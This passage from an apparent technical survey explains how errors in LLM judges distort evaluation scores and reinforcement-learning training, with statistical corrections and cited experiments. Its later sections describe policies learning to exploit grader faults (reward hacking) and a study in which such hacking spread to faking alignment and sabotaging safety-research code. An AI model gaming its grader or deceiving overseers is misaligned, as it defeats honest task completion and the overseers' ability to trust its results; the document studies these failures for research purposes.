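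The order can even reverse. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, it scores a copy of itself above a perfect model. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when they used answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, as the key for grading ten leading models. The ranking changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

### Errors in the human labels

Human raters also make mistakes, which can badly distort a grader's measured error rates. Suppose one rater mislabels a random 10% of the 100 outputs above. The rater will call 9 of the 90 correct outputs wrong, along with 9 of the 10 that really are wrong. A perfect grader would accept the 9 correct outputs among those 18, so its false-positive rate would appear to be 50%. Using the majority vote of three such raters lowers the apparent rate to about 21%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. That assumption may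 fail if they all misread the instructions in the same way.

Two such raters would agree with each other 82% of the time, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a useful benchmark, but a grader can exceed it. GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench experts slightly more than they agreed with each other, which a judge can do by making fewer random mistakes than an individual rater. The highest agreement a grader can reach depends on how noisy the labels are, and evaluators need several raters per output to estimate that noise.

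When raters disagree because they value different things, a majority label hides the disagreement. Adding raters would show the extent of the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

Human labels can also show how fine a scale a judge can use. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that its ratings distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. For this reason, the paper's own judge scores answers 0, 1 or 2.

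### Separating the judge, the system and the question

Agreement figures don't explain why graders differ. Suppose people give system A an average of 7 and system B an average of 6, and a judge gives them 5 and 4. The judge is two points stricter with both, so A still leads by one point. If the judge gives them 6 and 4 instead, A's lead grows to two points, perhaps because the judge comes from the same model family as A.

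Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, use a regression to estimate such effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score with a sum like this:

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(system) + β(question) + β(grader, question)

β₀ is the overall average. The next three terms measure how lenient the grader is, how good the system is and how easy the question is. The last term measures whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on a particular question. To look for favouritism, an evaluator can use a term for each pair of grader and system instead. The sum φ is a point on a continuous scale, and the regression also estimates the cut-points that divide this scale into scores from 1 to 10. A step from 3 to 4 therefore doesn't have to mean the same as a step from 8 to 9. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. The UK AI Security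 Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also works for pass-or-fail verdicts and for counts of mistakes.

In one example, Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement among any number of graders, was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than would be expected by chance. The regression showed that most of the disagreement came from people consistently giving higher scores than the model judges. After Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average leniency, α rose substantially. An evaluator could correct a consistent difference like this by adjusting the scores, but random disagreement would require more verdicts or a better judge.

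All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how large these effects are in real judges. The regression also can't determine whether the human scores or the judge's scores are correct. If people overrate confident answers and a judge doesn't, the estimated gap is the same as if people rated them accurately and the judge underrated them.

### Correcting a pass rate

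Pass-or-fail scores allow a simpler correction. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − b of the correct outputs and a share a of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

p = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a = a + θ(1 − a − b)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J.

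Suppose a grader with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10% passes 40% of one system's outputs and 60% of another's:

- First system: (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 28.6%
- Second system: (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 57.1%

The correction lowers both scores because this grader wrongly accepts more outputs than it wrongly rejects when fewer than two thirds are correct. Above two thirds, the correction would raise the score. It also widens the gap between the systems from 20 points to 28.6, because the grader's mistakes had narrowed it.

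The corrected scores are less certain than they look, because the error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the two error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the paper's variance formula gives a margin of about 8 points either way for the first system and 7 for the second, even if the grader marks unlimited outputs.

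An evaluator could instead ignore the grader and have people label 200 random outputs from the system. The margins would then be about 6 and 7 points, so the correction doesn't help here unless the same labels serve several systems. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the grader's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for the corrected score to beat human labels alone, and even then the advantage may hold only for systems that are right about half the time. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

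### Why each system needs its own error rates

Reusing one set of labels for many systems is tempting, but it assumes that the grader errs equally often on all of them. Suppose the second system writes more persuasively, so that the grader accepts 30% of its wrong outputs. Its corrected score is then

(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 50%

An evaluator who had measured the error rates only on the first system's outputs would have reported 57.1%.

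A shared correction also can't repair a wrong ranking. It subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, so the order stays the same (as long as J is positive) and the gaps widen. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can turn out. He had Mistral Large judge two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

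| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared correction nearly tripled an existing error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by a number close to zero made the interval useless. Prediction-powered inference, which doesn't divide by J, gave the right leader, but its interval still did not contain the true value.

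Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system before sharing any labels. This check can rule out sharing but can't show that it is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, with an interval that excluded zero.

Even a single error rate can be too uncertain for a reliable correction when the evaluator is counting something rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. The judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. But 3 mistakes in 94 are also compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%, which would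 raise the corrected figure to 4.6%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty but assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. In grading, the trusted measurements are human labels and the predictions are the judge's verdicts.

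Suppose people label 200 random outputs from a system, and the judge grades those and 10,000 others. On the 200, people accept 52% and the judge accepts 61%, so the judge's acceptance rate is 9 points too high. On the other 10,000, the judge accepts 60%, so the estimated share that people would accept is 60 − 9 = 51%.

The same calculation can start from the human labels. The judge passed slightly more of the labelled outputs than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly too good, so the estimate moves from 52% to 51%. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ to control how far it moves:

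estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

λ is near 1 when the judge's verdicts closely follow the human labels, and near 0 when the two are unrelated, in which case the evaluator keeps the human figure. With a well-chosen λ and enough labels, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. Even a heavily biased judge does not bias the estimate, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being scored.

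Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested prediction-powered inference on translations that people had already rated. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

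The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels and 0.9 saves about 81%. For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the human and automatic measurements of the difference in their scores on the same input. Gao and colleagues also found that testing both systems on the same inputs usually helps. Using different inputs raised the variance of comparisons based on human ratings by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

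Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives biased estimates if the share of correct outputs differs between the labelled sample and the set being scored, as it often will when the sample is old. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the grader's two error rates haven't changed. It is the better choice for a fixed set of labels and a grader with stable errors, while prediction-powered inference is safer if people can label a fresh sample for each system. Training a policy can change the grader's error rates on its outputs, so old labels may be unsuitable for either method.

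### A limit on the labels saved

Judges save the fewest expert labels when evaluators test the strongest systems. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The result assumes random sampling, pass-or-fail scores and a judge that is right at least half the time.

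For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes, rejecting 5 correct outputs and accepting 5 wrong ones. Only 5 of the 10 outputs it rejects are wrong. The judge makes as many mistakes as the system does, so its verdicts are weak evidence of which outputs are wrong. The squared correlation is about 0.2, and adding the judge's verdicts makes 200 human labels about as informative as 250.

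In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain was often far below a factor of two, and exceeded it only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit when the system was stronger than the judge.

The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could at best make each label as useful as four labels without the judge. A judge that runs code or has a reference answer might be that accurate, but this is less likely when the judge is grading a frontier model's essays or research plans.

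### Screening judges without labels

Some developers can't get expert labels until late in a project. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried to narrow down the candidate judges first. They had trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, and five judges scored the coaching on seven measures. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared the three judges that run on local hardware with the two commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured related models, and checked whether the choice of coaching model depended on the judge.

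The checks showed that some of one coach's replies were cut off and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations no other judge found. On six of the seven measures, two of the three local judges agreed with the two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other.

That is weak evidence that the local judges are good. A judge passed on a measure if the 95% interval for the difference in agreement included zero. Intervals widen as the sample shrinks, so a smaller study would have made it easier to pass. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove equivalence, and that judges with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors that they had only about two effective votes, which suggests that shared bias is a serious risk.

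Checks that don't use labels can rule out a broken judge, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is accurate. DeShong and colleagues propose a final stage in which experts grade the replies independently. A judge passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. No expert has graded the replies yet.

### Whether the score measures the right thing

Even a grader that reproduces expert labels perfectly can give a score with poor construct validity, meaning that the score doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of good validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematical reasoning test correlated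 more strongly with scores on reading tests than with scores on other maths tests, the test's name would be misleading.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

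Many benchmarks also reused whatever questions were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME. Students take this exam without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that its creators describe as a test of informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a weakness in either can lower the score. Bean and colleagues suggest having models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and letting the grader calculate the result. An arithmetic slip would then no longer count as a failure of reasoning. They consider GSM8K broadly valid as a test of school maths, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

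The review's percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.524. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of judges directly. A valid judge should change its verdict when the property it is grading changes, and only then. Most bias tests, such as swapping two answers or padding one of them, check only that the verdict stays the same when that property hasn't changed, so a judge that gave every output the same verdict would pass them all.

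The property in this experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format, while others changed the claim itself, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits mattered. Chen and colleagues had seven judges give graded scores, then chose cut-offs so that every judge ignored at least 90% of the edits that did not matter.

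At those settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. All seven were more likely to notice when an edit broadened a claim than when it merely made the claim sound more certain. A looser cut-off would catch more of the relevant edits but also more of the irrelevant ones. Coarse scoring may also explain some of the misses. The experiment covers only one property, so judges may be more sensitive when they grade something more clear-cut.

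Agreement with human labels might not have revealed this weakness. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as their length, and tested them on five public sets of labels. The predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent this by making sure the preferred answer was never the longer one, but then picking the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore agree with many of these labels without assessing quality. The labels may still be right, since people can have good reasons to prefer a longer or shorter answer.

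## What grading errors do to training and selection

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct an average score. This correction doesn't help someone who needs one working answer, because it doesn't identify which accepted outputs are wrong. It doesn't help much in training either, because each wrong verdict changes the model a little.

### Resampling until something passes

The simplest way to select with a grader is to have a model attempt a task repeatedly until the grader accepts an output. As before, let θ be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

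precision = θ(1 − b) / (θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a)

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, precision is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. If it succeeds 1% of the time, precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%.

Further attempts can't raise these figures, because each attempt is a fresh draw and the first accepted output is as likely to be wrong on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after n attempts as precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s is the chance that the grader accepts any one attempt. For the two models above:

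| Attempts | 10% model: at least one correct | 10% model: correct answer selected | 1% model: at least one correct | 1% model: correct answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 68% | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% | over 99.9% | 16% |

A grader with no false positives has no such ceiling. With a proof checker and a sound formal statement, false negatives only mean that the model needs more attempts.

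Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on resampling using short programming problems. They selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and then checked them with EvalPlus's much larger set. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often if they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many programs they generated, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try.

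Iyengar's figures seem to contradict this, but the two papers divide by different totals. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, while the other paper reports the share of accepted programs that were wrong. On the same benchmark, Iyengar's figure was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model writes 20 correct programs out of 100 and the tests accept 5% of its wrong ones. That makes 4 false positives among 24 accepted programs, or 17%. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs out of 100 and the tests accept 30% of its wrong ones, there are only 3 false positives among 93 accepted programs, or 3%, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

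Extra attempts can do harm if wrong answers are penalised. The model solves the easy tasks early, so late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where accepted answers are least likely to be right. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. This follows from the formula for penalising wrong answers. At a penalty of 4, an answer is worth submitting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, and answers from the 10% model above never exceed 68%.

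### Stricter thresholds and extra judges

If a grader gives a numerical score, the developer can raise precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, by accepting only very high scores. Suppose a strict threshold accepts half of the correct outputs but only 0.1% of the wrong ones. For the model that is correct on 1% of attempts, precision then rises from 16% to 83%, though the model needs about 167 attempts for each accepted output.

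Whether such a threshold exists depends on the grader's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted at each threshold. Gupta and Joshi cite a proof in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) that the best reachable accuracy depends on the part of this curve near zero false positives. Measurements with a few attempts per task give little information about that part. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the generator's coverage to the analysis, since a perfect threshold is useless if no attempt is correct.

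Strict grading does more harm than good when there are few attempts to choose from. For an agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt with a model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no other attempt to use instead. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict threshold helped.

Adding judges helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers relative to acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts, all from a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong ones also rose, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the extra verdicts did not help selection. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight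 judges, and voting can't correct errors that most judges share. On GPQA's science questions, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and selection from 64 candidates improved by 4.8 points.

Since the best choice varies this much, Iyengar recommends labelling a small pilot sample and using it to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of grading. In his tests, some version of this method always came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight.

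### One false positive in a group of eight

In selection, a wrongly accepted output does its damage once. In training, it also makes similar outputs more likely. Written as a formula, the GRPO calculation described earlier gives each output an advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes its probability up or down:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

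Suppose two of eight outputs are correct. With accurate verdicts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. If the grader also accepts one of the wrong outputs, the mean becomes 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48:

| | Two correct outputs | One wrong output that the grader may accept | Five other wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts | +1.73 each | −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| One false positive | +1.29 each | +1.29 | −0.77 each |

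A third of the upward push now goes to a wrong output, and the correct ones get less than before.

The effect is worse on a task the model can't yet solve. If all eight outputs are wrong and the grader rejects them all, the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader accepts one by mistake, that output gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the group has no correct output to offset it.

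### Random errors and the sign of J

Whether such mistakes matter in the long run depends first on whether they are random, meaning that the probability of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. If they are random, a correct output scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a. The difference is 1 − a − b, which is Youden's J again.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the share w of wrong outputs on a task changes over time as

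dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive while w is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong outputs die out, and noise only slows this down. With equal error rates of 25%, J is 0.5 and training takes roughly twice as long.
- If J is zero, rewards carry no information about correctness, and the policy drifts.
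- If J is below zero, the grader prefers wrong outputs on average, and they take over.

In the first case, according to Rad and colleagues, grading errors change how fast a model learns but not whether it improves. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

The equation also suggests that the kind of error matters even when J is the same. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of these experiments, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. While most outputs are wrong, false positives add more spread to the rewards than false negatives do, which makes σ larger and learning slower. By the same reasoning, false negatives should slow learning more than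 false positives once most outputs are correct.

In a 2025 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated a large share of wrong rewards. With the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With the rewards reversed for 50% of the questions, which gives a J of zero, it learned nothing.

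Other results in the survey are less comforting. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the study reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. In a different study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. A third study found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. It trained for a fixed time and penalised the policy for moving away from the original model. Under such a penalty, training on a weaker signal settles at a worse balance between reward and penalty, so longer training may not close the gap. The "rate, not fate" result therefore applies to unlimited training without that penalty, whereas many real runs are limited in length and use the penalty.

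### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real graders seldom err at random. They accept or reject outputs with particular features, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid those features. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults like these in an otherwise perfect grader. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training:

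| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing a certain word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
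| Accepts any output containing a certain other word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies learned to avoid the format that the grader rejected, and lost little by doing so. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to do its math in Chinese.

The learnable false positives were much more damaging. When the grader accepted near misses, it was giving nearly all outputs the same passing reward by about step 50, so learning stalled with many answers still wrong. The first of the two words had a similar effect, because the models added it to working that was otherwise mostly sound. The second word tended to appear in outputs that made up the results of calculations. Rewarding the word reinforced this behavior, and the models lost the ability to add.

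J would not have given a warning, because a grader that wrongly accepts only outputs with a rare feature starts with a J close to 1, which falls only as the policy learns the feature. Egashira and colleagues propose looking instead at how often the feature appears before training and at its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with the feature would get from a perfect grader. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time rewarding a different short phrase. Common phrases tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded, because the policy found correct answers first.

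A grader with a lower error rate can lead to worse results. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final accuracy was lower. Presumably the policy learned to give answers on that side. By contrast, when the harmful word earned a reward only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it, and training went almost normally.

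These results come from arithmetic with artificial faults, but Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern in their survey. With one model judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into outputs with no content. Programming tests that passed some wrong solutions inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on held-out tests. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no easy way to produce more of them. The harm from wrong reference answers fell between these two cases. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced.

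### A more accurate checker that trained a worse model

Huang and colleagues compared real checkers by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition maths and averaging its accuracy over six benchmarks. With a rule-based checker alone, the best version of the model reached 55.0%. Adding the 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks the rules' rejections recovered false negatives and raised accuracy by 2.3 points, to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

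They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, grading a sample of the same outputs, found that true accuracy was falling. The policy had learned to produce certain outputs that contained no answer but that the checker accepted. The best version of the policy, from before the collapse, scored 55.6%, hardly more than with the rules alone.

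The untrained checker also accepted many such outputs when the researchers tested it directly, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the fault. If so, a stronger policy might find it. The rewards from a checker that gives only a verdict stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, although this comparison would not reveal a fault that both graders share.

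### Gains from random rewards

One result seems to break the theory altogether. Rewards assigned at random have a J of zero, so they shouldn't teach anything, yet they produced the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability in relative terms. With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 1% to 1.2%, but one at 85% can go all the way to 100%. The limit therefore favours what the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in a code-like style that works well for maths.
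- **Memorisation.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random training may simply have made it easier for the model to recall answers. On a new benchmark that it can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **A strong starting model.** A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

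Memorisation best explains why the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer exam, but it doesn't explain gains in other model families. The studies also used different prompts and settings, so the question is still open. Whatever the answer, a gain on MATH-500 with this model is poor evidence that a reward works. Researchers can check a reward by training a copy of the model on random rewards and seeing how much of the gain remains.

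### Whether reward hacking spreads

A policy that learns to cheat on one kind of task may start to misbehave on others. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to be aligned, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research. Safety training on chat conversations restored good behaviour in chats, but problems remained when the model worked as an agent.

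The spread largely disappeared when the training prompt permitted cheating in that setting, even though the model kept cheating. This suggests that the harm came from the model learning to do something it took to be forbidden, more than from the cheating itself. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

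Reward hacking can also spread from one model to another through training data. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models first learned to imitate a set of solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off rather than collapsing. With so few models, the difference in severity is suggestive at best.

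### Remedies and what researchers tested them on

Most remedies target one kind of error, and Gupta and Joshi found none that anyone had shown to work against random errors, systematic errors and exploitable ones together. The main options are:

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the update for known error rates | False negatives that depend on format | 31.2 with the adjustment, 20.4 without | Failed on wrong references based on the model's own mistakes |
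| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | Natural false negatives | Gains of 2 to 3 points | The small model can add exploitable false positives |
| Retrain the judge on known exploits | False positives that a policy had found | Prevented all 8 collapses | A new search still found working exploits |
| Repair the weakest tests | Leaky programming tests | Fixing 18 test suites removed about half of the expected false positives | Covers only the tests that someone audits |
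| Use a perfect grader for some steps | Planted false positives | Turned plateaus into delays | Few real tasks have such a grader |
| Penalise signs of hacking inside the model | A grader that the policy could overwrite | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of outputs | Tested on one exploit |

The first remedy looks strongest in its own test, but its gains shrank to between 1.2 and 2.8 points over a rule-based reward when the errors came from real checkers. It also assumes fixed error rates, but these change as a policy learns to exploit the grader.

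Using the perfect grader in the fifth row every tenth step was enough to counter the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues had produced, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct answers.

For tasks with short answers, Huang and colleagues' results support using rules to make the first decision and a model that gives only a verdict to recheck the rejections. For programs and agents, the more direct remedy is to repair the tests and block the policy's access to them. In one set of tool-use tasks in the survey, such measures cut exploits from 6.5% of cases to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, though the researchers tested finished models, not models in training.

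The evidence for these findings is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single training run. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training. None studied grader errors while training agents on long tasks, where a policy has the most opportunities to tamper with the grader.

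Until such studies exist, a developer can't assume that a grader's measured accuracy will last through a training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of the run, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. In Huang and colleagues' failed run, the gap between the reward and the more trustworthy score exposed the problem.
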